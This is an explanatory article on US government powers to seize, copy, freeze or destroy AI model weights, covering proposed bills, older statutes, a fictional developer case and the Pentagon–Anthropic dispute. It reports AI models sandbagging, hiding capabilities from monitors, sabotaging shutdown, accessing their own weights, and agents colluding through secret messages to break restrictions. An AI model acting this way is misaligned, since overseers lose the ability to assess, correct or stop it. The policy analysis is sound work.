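# Government seizure of AI model weights and training materials: custody, court approval and standard of proof

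## What would be seized, and what seizing it means

Government seizure of AI model weights means that a public authority takes the files that make up an AI model, or control of those files, from the company that developed it. A government might do this to get evidence that the company broke a rule, to stop people from using a dangerous model, to protect the model from theft if it doubts the company can, or to run the model itself. People use the word "seizure" loosely for all of these, and sometimes for orders under which the government takes nothing. Most of the relevant proposals and court rulings are American.

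### Weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers and connected to each other. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. Developers produce these numbers through training rather than choosing them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of advanced AI, training consists of running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The result is a file containing a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of a bill, an AI model is its set of weights.

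Most people use a model through a website or app, which sends their text to the developer's servers and returns an answer. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, distinguishes this kind of access from possession of the weights, which lets the holder do far more. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how developers could protect the weights, concluded that a holder needs only two other things to use the model, computing power and the architecture. RAND put the price of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It thought a holder might be able to work out the architecture, meaning the layout of the network into which the weights fit, from the file that contains them. The holder also avoids the expense of developing the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing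 a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Whoever holds the weights file more or less holds the model, but officials who seize it get something less guarded than the product on sale. The product also includes other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and answers, and those filters do not come with the weights. Some of the safety training is in the weights, but a holder can remove it by fine-tuning, which is a further and much cheaper round of training on new data.

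The file containing a large model's weights is big by household standards but would take up little space in a data centre. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model that anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and a few related numbers). At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Running such a model is harder than storing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest open models still require substantial computing power and expertise, which a government would have or could hire.

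### Training materials and infrastructure

Training materials are what the developer used to make the weights and could use to make them again. They include the data, the training code, records of how training and testing went, and checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved at particular points during training.

Developers save checkpoints so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. An investigator could use a series of them to work out roughly when a capability appeared. A late checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model, so a developer that has lost the final weights but kept the last checkpoint has lost little. Early checkpoints carry a separate risk because they lack any safety training that came later. Developers first train a general "base model" on huge amounts of data and refine its behaviour afterwards.

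Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can repeat a model's training from the weights alone, without the data and the code. A government that seized only the weights could run and test the model, but would have to guess how it came by a given behaviour and whether anyone at the company intended it. The developer could train a replacement if it kept its data and code. The first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Retraining would therefore mean a real delay, though a rich company could wait it out.

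Seizing the training materials as well would lengthen the delay but probably not make it permanent. Developers often gather training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND observed, and could obtain much of it again. The know-how is even harder to remove. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe it as scattered across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. They argue that a stolen weight file gives a thief a working model at once, whereas stolen know-how gives the capacity to build one model after another. They have spies and competitors in mind, but the contrast also applies to a government, because the engineers would still know how to build the model after officials seized the servers.

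A seizure could also cover infrastructure, which includes the servers and chips that run the model and the access keys, meaning the passwords and cryptographic keys that open the files or machines. If a developer has encrypted every copy of the weights, someone who takes every key can lock all the copies without seizing any servers, as long as nobody has kept an unencrypted copy or a spare key.

What counts as part of a "model" is a matter of choice. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on military uses of AI, lists components that someone might tamper with. The list includes system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), safety filters, monitoring systems and the mechanisms for updating the model, as well as training data and checkpoints. A judge who signs an order to seize "the model" has to decide which of these components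 the order covers.

### Why copying changes the problem

A government can take a perfect copy of a model's weights and leave the developer with a working model, whereas an owner whose car is seized no longer has it. The developer can keep serving customers, but it is no longer the only holder of the weights, and there is one more copy that could be stolen.

Depriving the developer of the model is a much larger job. Officials have to find every copy, including backups, and remove or lock it. If they miss one, the developer still has the model. Inspecting one server cannot show whether another holds a copy. The size of the file helps a little. RAND judged that files of several terabytes make unauthorised copying easier to monitor, and the transfer records used to detect theft could also help an investigator trace where the copies went.

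In practice, a government can deprive a holder of a model only if the developer has not published the weights. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The NTIA explains that download sites can take the file down, but people who already have it can still pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls.

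Near-copies cause a further difficulty. A developer can store the weights with less precision, remove some of them, or fine-tune them, and each change produces a different file that may do almost everything the original did. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first one's answers. Read strictly, the definition in the House draft would make each of these a separate model, since each has its own set of values, so an order using that definition could cover the original model but miss a compressed version of it.

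### Five acts that go by one name

Of the possible government actions in the table, only taking custody and taking ownership are meant to leave the developer without the model.

| Act | What the government does | What the developer can still do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying for inspection | Takes a copy and leaves everything else in place | Carry on as before | Evidence |
| Freeze order | Orders the developer to keep the material but not use, move, change or delete it | Store the frozen material | Preserving evidence |
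| Shutdown order | Orders the developer to stop running the model or to cut off its users | Keep, study, change or delete the files | Stopping use |
| Custody | Holds the material, or has a court or neutral keeper hold it, without becoming its owner | Ask for the material back | Preventing theft or tampering |
| Taking ownership (nationalisation) | Becomes the owner | Ask for payment | Public use |

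Freeze orders and shutdown orders are easy to confuse because freezing every copy of a commercial model also halts the service. But under a shutdown order alone, the developer could still retrain or erase the model, destroying the evidence. A freeze order prevents this if the developer obeys it. Since the copies are identical, a court could freeze one complete set, with its checkpoints and logs, and let the business run on another.

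American officials and legislators have recently turned to shutting AI systems down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, announces a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm. The export-control order of June 2026, which Rozenshtein analyses in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), is another example of shutdown. The developer Anthropic withdrew two models from all users, and the government did not take the weights.

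An agency has full custody of a model's weights only if the developer's own copies are removed or locked. If the developer keeps a usable set, the agency has only a copy, even if official documents call it custody. Full custody is the natural choice when officials doubt that the developer would obey a freeze, or when they trust the developer but think its security is too weak to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Custody gradually becomes ownership if the government starts running the model for its own purposes and never gives it back.

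### The ladder of proof

A standard of proof is how convinced a court must be before it finds a fact. American law has several, and four of them matter most here, from the weakest to the strongest:

- **Probable cause:** reasonable grounds to believe something. This is the standard for a search warrant.
- **Preponderance of the evidence:** more likely than not. This is the usual standard in civil cases.
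- **Clear and convincing evidence:** evidence that shows a fact to be highly probable.
- **Proof beyond a reasonable doubt:** proof that leaves no reasonable doubt. This is the standard for a criminal conviction.

Only the preponderance standard has a clear numerical equivalent, a probability above 50 per cent. Lawyers generally understand probable cause to require less than that. A lower standard makes a court more likely to take a harmless model from an honest company, while a higher one makes it more likely to leave a dangerous model where it is because the evidence fell short.

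### A fictional case: Northmere and Tern

Suppose an American developer, Northmere, has a model named Tern with one trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights fill two terabytes. Northmere keeps a full copy in each of three data centres and serves customers from all of them. It owns the first, in Ohio. The second is in Oregon, where Northmere rents space from a cloud company and also keeps the checkpoints and training data. The third is in Ireland and belongs to an Irish subsidiary. Thirty engineers hold keys that open the weights.

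Suppose also that the law requires Northmere to report dangerous capabilities to a regulator, and that Northmere has reported none. A departing engineer gives the regulator a page of internal test results. According to the page, Tern broke into a replica of a power grid's control network in 7 of 20 attempts, without human help. Northmere replies that the test used an early checkpoint and a faulty set-up, and that the finished model cannot do this.

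The regulator tests Tern through the ordinary public service and finds nothing alarming. The capability may not exist, Northmere's filters may have blocked the requests, or Tern may have been sandbagging (performing below its real ability in a test). If Tern was sandbagging, Northmere's managers might not know of the capability either. Officials with a copy of the weights could test Tern without the filters and could fine-tune it to draw out abilities it does not show by default. The checkpoints and logs would help establish what the company knew.

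Taking a copy, though, would leave Tern in service at all three sites. If the regulator wants custody instead, the obstacles differ by site. In Ohio, officers with a court order can enter and deal with Northmere's own staff. In Oregon, the cloud company controls the building and the machines, and other customers' data may be on the same hardware. In Ireland, an American court order does not by itself give anyone the right to enter the premises, so the regulator would need the Irish authorities or would have to compel Northmere to act from the United States. Timing is a problem at every site, because any of the thirty engineers could send a fourth copy elsewhere in about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection.

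## Proposed laws that would let the government take model weights

Some American proposals for dealing with a dangerous AI model would have the government seize its weights or get a copy, and others would have the developer preserve or destroy them. None had become law by early December 2026. The bills now before Congress will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

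### Seizure in a presidential emergency

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, has proposed the clearest power to seize weights. It has published two model laws, which have no legal force but are complete drafts that it hopes a member of Congress will introduce. The first was the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, and the Responsible AI Act succeeded it in April 2025.

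Under the 2024 draft, the president could declare an emergency lasting up to a year, with power to seize model weights. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) adds compensation for innocent parties. Its emergency powers are part of a permanent licensing system, in which permits depend on audits by independent private firms and a dedicated government office oversees AI. Officials would therefore know a good deal about a model before any emergency arose. The draft also provides for hardware monitoring, which might help them find running copies, since a model of Tern's size needs many specialised chips, but would not help them find a backup on a disk.

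Developers tend to replace their leading models in less than a year, so a company that got its weights back at the end of a one-year limit on custody might find that few customers still wanted the model. Compensation therefore matters even if the government returns every file.

It is harder to say who counts as innocent. If officers removed servers from the building in Oregon where Northmere rents space, the cloud company would clearly be innocent, and so would any other customers with data on those machines. But suppose that tests in custody showed that Tern really could attack a power grid, and that Northmere's managers had not known. The company would have done nothing knowingly wrong, yet the officials would have been right to take the model. Northmere gets paid if "innocent" means free of fault, and gets nothing if it means that the model turned out to be harmless. (The Constitution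 may require payment whatever the statute provides.)

### Banning possession and supervising destruction

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now S. 5493 in the Senate, on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill treats two kinds of system as superintelligence: one that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and one that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. The bill would also pause development of advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to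 build or sell advanced AI.

The ban also covers systems well short of superintelligence. No person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, starting with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

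The word "possess" matters most for the weights, because it makes keeping the files illegal even if nobody runs them. If the ban covered only deployment, a developer could comply by switching off the service and leaving the files where they are. The listed traits also include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. If Tern has that ability, Northmere would be breaking the law in Ohio and Oregon by storing the weights, and probably by storing any checkpoint with the same ability. The leaked test used an early checkpoint, but that would not help Northmere if it still had that checkpoint.

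A developer that wanted to obey such a ban quickly might delete everything, including the evidence. In their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, would have the new department supervise the destruction of superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

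The government could supervise the destruction of a model without taking custody of it, if Northmere's engineers deleted the files while inspectors watched. The department would still have to locate every copy, and someone would have to guard the weights between the decision that a system was illegal and its deletion. The summary does not specify who would guard them, and it includes no deadline for going to court, no standard of proof and no procedure for a developer that wants its model back. The summary is only about a page long, so these omissions are weak evidence that the bill has the same gaps. They matter more here than they would in a law on custody, because a court can order officials to return a wrongly taken model only if it still exists.

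Removing a capability is less drastic than removing the whole model, but it may not last, because a later holder might be able to restore the capability by fine-tuning. The sponsors seem to have had such modifications in mind, since they count a system as superintelligence in their summary if it "can easily be modified" to reach that level. To apply this test, officials would have to judge the weights by what a skilled holder could turn them into.

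The maximum penalty for a person would be 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company. A dissolved company's property normally goes to its creditors and then to its shareholders, so a law that dissolves an AI developer needs a rule to keep them from receiving dangerous weights.

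ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, which would deal only with recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI) and might win some Republican votes. When an interviewer asked how that ban would work, Casar referred back to the larger bill. Some British lawmakers also want to ban superintelligence, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

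### Shutting a model down and leaving the weights with the company

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Congressmen Lieu and Moran, is much narrower. Under it, the company would keep the weights throughout. Roll Call covered the bill in July in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The bill applies only to large commercial operators. It covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others through an online service or something similar and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year. Under the current definitions, the bill would not cover a laboratory that sold nothing, however capable its model.

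The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
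- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting access to its own weights without permission.

Behavior during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing does not count. This exclusion would probably protect Northmere from an order, because the leaked page describes a test attack on a replica of a control network. If Tern hid its abilities when the regulator tried it through the public service, the Secretary might call that concealment from a monitoring mechanism, but Northmere could reply that the regulator's trial was also structured testing. The Secretary would most likely have to wait for Tern to misbehave in real use. The exclusion therefore protects companies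 from orders based on suspicion, but delays action when the suspicion is correct.

An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It can require the company to stop running the model, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the system down. The company must then preserve the weights and the telemetry (automatic records of the system's operation), tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review.

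The duty to preserve is a weak freeze. Northmere could not delete Tern's weights, but it could still study them, copy them to a fourth site or fine-tune a copy, as long as the original survived and the order did not forbid it. The duty also does not cover the training data, code or earlier checkpoints, which an investigator would need to find out how Tern learned to attack a power grid.

It is somewhat unclear whether an order could go as far as custody. The Secretary may order "action" that "may include" the four listed steps. Because the list is not exhaustive, a bold official might claim that handing over the weights also counts as an action. That reading fits badly with the company's duty to preserve the weights, and a court would probably want clearer wording before it let an agency take something so valuable.

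No official has to go to court to keep an order in force. Suppose the Secretary orders Northmere to shut Tern down at noon on a Monday. Northmere has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and Tern stays off in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. Northmere can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the original order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for the order. Northmere could ask the court to suspend the order while it considers the case, but the bill doesn't make suspension automatic.

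The text has no standard of proof either. The Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred. The text also has no clause on compensation for lost business, even if the determination turns out to be wrong.

The fines are large enough to make most companies obey. A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for breaking an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so one day's maximum fine for breaking an emergency order would equal about two weeks of that revenue. The company would get notice and a chance for a hearing before it had to pay a fine, but it could contest a shutdown only after the shutdown took effect. The Attorney General could also sue in a federal district court, which is perhaps the most likely route to a court order against a company that ignored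 the Secretary.

Senators have been working on a bill that would let the federal government act earlier, by blocking the release of unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that the draft under negotiation would also put a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Blocking a release would keep a model from the public but leave the weights with the developer.

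### Handing over a copy on request

S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would let the U.S. government obtain model weights without an emergency. The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a programme that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, developers would have to take part and provide whatever materials the programme requested, including the underlying code, training data, weights and detailed information about the architecture.

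This is a power to copy materials for inspection. It would be the most useful of these powers for a regulator in the Northmere case, because officials could test Tern's weights directly without first showing that anything was wrong. But if the department asked for everything on the list, it would also have most of what a thief would need to recreate the model.

The programme would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If Tern uses all its trillion parameters for every token, it would reach the Sanders-Casar threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens and the S. 2938 threshold after about 17 trillion.

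Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. At the minimum rate, a year of refusal would cost $365 million, roughly what it costs to develop a leading system. A rich company might pay that for a while to keep its weights private, but it could not be sure how much it would owe because the daily fine could be higher.

S. 2938 also includes nationalisation among the options for officials to study. Congress would have to pass another law before the government could nationalise a developer.

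Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Legisletter showed no later action as of June 2026. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would also set up an Energy Department programme with the same name. Her office says the programme would evaluate advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.

### The dispute over emergency powers

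The main objection to open-ended emergency powers is that they let the same person declare the emergency and use the powers it unlocks. A president who disliked a particular AI company could declare an emergency based on its test results and take its most valuable property, and a court might not review the evidence until much later. A time limit helps only if the law also restricts renewal. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents of both parties renewed it every year for more than four decades.

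Vague triggers give officials more discretion. Reason objects that the Sanders-Casar bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that by the sponsors' own account today's models already have some of the forbidden traits. When they introduced the bill, the sponsors said that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If every leading model meets the test for government action, the test does little to restrain the official who applies it.

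Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning one that stops expression before it happens. His objection was to the whole proposal, not only its emergency clause. In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz dismissed this as what one would expect from Cato and asked for critics whose warnings about unconstitutional or unworkable bills were better calibrated. That may be fair to Duffield, but it does not answer the constitutional objection, which depends largely on whether courts treat weights as speech.

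Supporters reply that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous system, and that the companies have not shown they will do so themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got access to the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if they could no longer keep a system safe, and the sponsors argue that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

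In a statement from his office, Rep. Lieu says he wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, and cites the White House's recent clampdowns on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those clampdowns are probably the best argument for writing an emergency power into law, because the executive branch acted without a statute made for the purpose. Without one, the country may be left with improvised powers that have fewer limits.

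The July incident also shows how hard it is to define what should trigger the law. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, OpenAI could have argued that this was structured testing and that no covered incident had occurred. The government would have had a decent answer, since the agents broke into another company's systems and the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But lawyers could have spent days arguing the point while the agents were running.

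All this makes a good case for a power to switch a system off, but a weaker one for a power to take its weights. The sponsors' examples involve companies that lost control of their systems or noticed the problem too late, and a shutdown order would deal with those cases as long as the company obeyed it.

Some critics accept that the danger is serious but want a narrower government power. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that the problem needed "a more measured approach".

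### The proposals compared

A high standard of proof would also limit the power. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require clear and convincing evidence, and the sponsors' summary of the Sanders-Casar bill includes no such requirement. In the table, "silent" means that the bill's own text has no rule on the point, while a dash does not indicate whether it has one.

| | Center for AI Policy model laws | Sanders-Casar ban (S. 5493) | AI Kill Switch Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) |
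|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | President | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Secretary of Homeland Security | Department of Energy |
| Trigger | Declared emergency | Superintelligence, or a precursor trait | Covered incident outside testing | Training with more than 10^26 operations |
| What happens to the weights | Government may seize them | Possession banned; department supervises destruction of superintelligence | Company preserves them | Company hands them over on request |
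| How long it lasts | Up to a year (2024) | Ban is permanent | Silent | — |
| Government's deadline for going to court | — | — | Silent; company has 60 days to petition | — |
| Standard of proof | — | — | Silent | — |
| Return | — | — | Not needed; company keeps the weights | — |
| Compensation | For innocent parties (2025) | — | Silent | — |
| Penalties | — | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Up to $20 million a day for breaking an order | At least $1 million a day |
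| Status, early December 2026 | Drafts without legal force | Bill, not enacted | Bill, not enacted | Bill, not enacted |

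## Powers governments already have

Officials who wanted Tern's weights today would have to rely not on those bills but on older statutes, most of which Congress wrote for factories, radio stations, shipments and foreign assets. Several would let the government control what a developer does with a model. A few could let it obtain the weights, but only in narrow circumstances.

### Seizure without a statute

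The leading case on a president who takes private property without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1952. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952. President Truman feared a shortage of steel for weapons, so on 8 April he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The takeover was largely nominal, since Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies sued, a district judge ruled for them within about three weeks, and the Supreme Court agreed, six to three, on 2 June. The government returned the mills and the strike went ahead.

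Justice Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed the president to take property at the time, the Selective Service Act of 1948 and the Defense Production Act of 1950, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had considered seizure as a way to deal with strikes and rejected it. Black did not accept that the president's powers as commander in chief allowed him to take factories at home to keep production going.

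Lawyers now rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

- **With Congress's authorisation**, express or implied, the president's power is at its greatest.
- **Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power**, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends heavily on circumstances.
- **Against Congress's will**, express or implied, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". The president can win only if the Constitution gives the office a power that Congress cannot take away.

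Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. If a president sent officers to take Tern without a statute, Northmere would argue that the same category applies. Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property, let it lapse, and attached strict conditions to the seizure powers it kept. The government would reply that Congress has never considered and rejected the seizure of an AI model. It could also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let a president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. But presidents have no comparable history of taking software, so Northmere probably has the better argument.

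Winning might not help Northmere much, though. The steel companies got their mills back after 55 days, still in working order. In that time, officials could copy Tern, test it and learn most of what they wanted to know.

The government's position is much stronger if it can find a statute. The table shows the main candidates.

| Power | Does it reach the weights? | What the government could get |
|---|---|---|
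| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, as a product or as information | Priority service, possibly a copy |
| Plant-seizure clause, Selective Service Act | Indirectly, through the facility | Temporary custody of the facility |
| Export controls | Yes | Control over transfers; seizure of unlawful shipments |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | If a foreign person has an interest in them | A freeze; ownership only after hostilities or an attack |
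| Communications Act, section 606 | Doubtful | Closure or use of communications equipment |
| Invention secrecy orders | Only what a patent application discloses | The inventor's silence |
| Eminent domain | Only with a further statute | Ownership |

### The Defense Production Act

The power best suited to a seizure no longer exists. Title II of the original Defense Production Act let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials needed for national defence if the need was immediate and there was no other way to get them on fair terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* lists this among several broad economic powers that Congress let lapse after the Korean War. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, dates the lapse to 1953, when Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII.

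Title III of the Defense Production Act provides money for industry, while Title I lets the president compel a company to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can use Title I when he deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The president must make further findings, including that a material is scarce and essential, before controlling its general distribution on the civilian market.

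A Title I order could make Northmere serve the military before its other customers. But Commerce Department regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. Northmere sells access to Tern but has never sold the weights, so it could cite this exception if the government ordered them. A supplier can also refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Senior Commerce officials can override these exceptions, but even then the government would be buying a copy of the weights, and Northmere would keep its own.

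Title VII offers another way to get a copy, because its section 705 lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect a company's records, premises and property when needed to administer the Act. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) traces President Biden's 2023 reporting rules for AI developers to this section. Those rules, which President Trump has since revoked, required companies to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights of powerful models and how those weights were protected, but did not require anyone to hand them over.

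An official could go further and ask for the weights as "information", since the word is broad enough to cover them. A right to inspect property might also allow tests on Northmere's own machines. But officials would need to connect the request to a purpose of the Act, such as assessing what industry can supply for defence, and keeping a copy indefinitely would be harder to justify. If Northmere refused a subpoena, the government would have to ask a federal district court to enforce it, and the company could object there. The Act's criminal penalties for a wilful violation are modest, at up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The prison term might worry executives, but the fine would matter little to a large company.

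Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025 and was later extended to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in its August text of a stopgap funding bill, among provisions that run to 11 December. The bill became law on 2 September, according to Smith (2026), *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. In October, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under the Act (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The Act therefore appears to be in force in early December 2026, but probably only until 11 December unless Congress renews it again.

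In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act for five years but limit the priority power in Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. If the bill became law, a president would have to declare an emergency before using Title I on an AI developer, which past presidents have done with little difficulty.

### Taking over a plant

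The plant-seizure clause in the Selective Service Act, now at section 3816 of Title 50 of the US Code, is one of the two statutes that Truman could have used if he had met its conditions. It is still in force. Officials must follow these steps:

1. The president determines that national security requires prompt delivery of articles or materials.
2. Congress has authorised the government to buy them exclusively for the armed forces or for the atomic energy programme.
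3. An agency places an order with a company able to produce them, and tells the company that the order comes under this clause.
4. The company refuses the order, fills it late, fails to give it priority, or will not supply at a fair price.
5. The president may then take immediate possession of the company's plant, mine or other facility and have an agency run it to produce the goods.

The government must pay fair compensation, including rent for the plant. No judge has to approve the seizure beforehand.

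This clause does allow custody, at least of a building and the machines in it. If officials took over the Ohio data centre, they would also have the weights on its servers. But the clause would be hard to invoke. Tern is a commercial product, so Congress has presumably not authorised its purchase "exclusively" for the armed forces. A version built for the military might qualify if a court accepted that a model is an "article" and a data centre is a facility that produces it. A judge could find that plausible, since training produces a file, but the clause was plainly written for physical supplies.

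The clause also has the wrong purpose. Congress wanted goods delivered, so the clause helps when a government wants to run a model that a company refuses to supply. It does not help a regulator who thinks Tern is dangerous and wants nobody to run it. A similar statute on industrial mobilisation has the same weakness. It lets the president take over plants that make, or could readily make, arms and military supplies when the country is at war or war is imminent.

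### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes much of the dispute. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used special versions called Claude Gov on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

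Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company on 24 February 2026 and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

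Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government chose to exclude the company instead of compelling it, although Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

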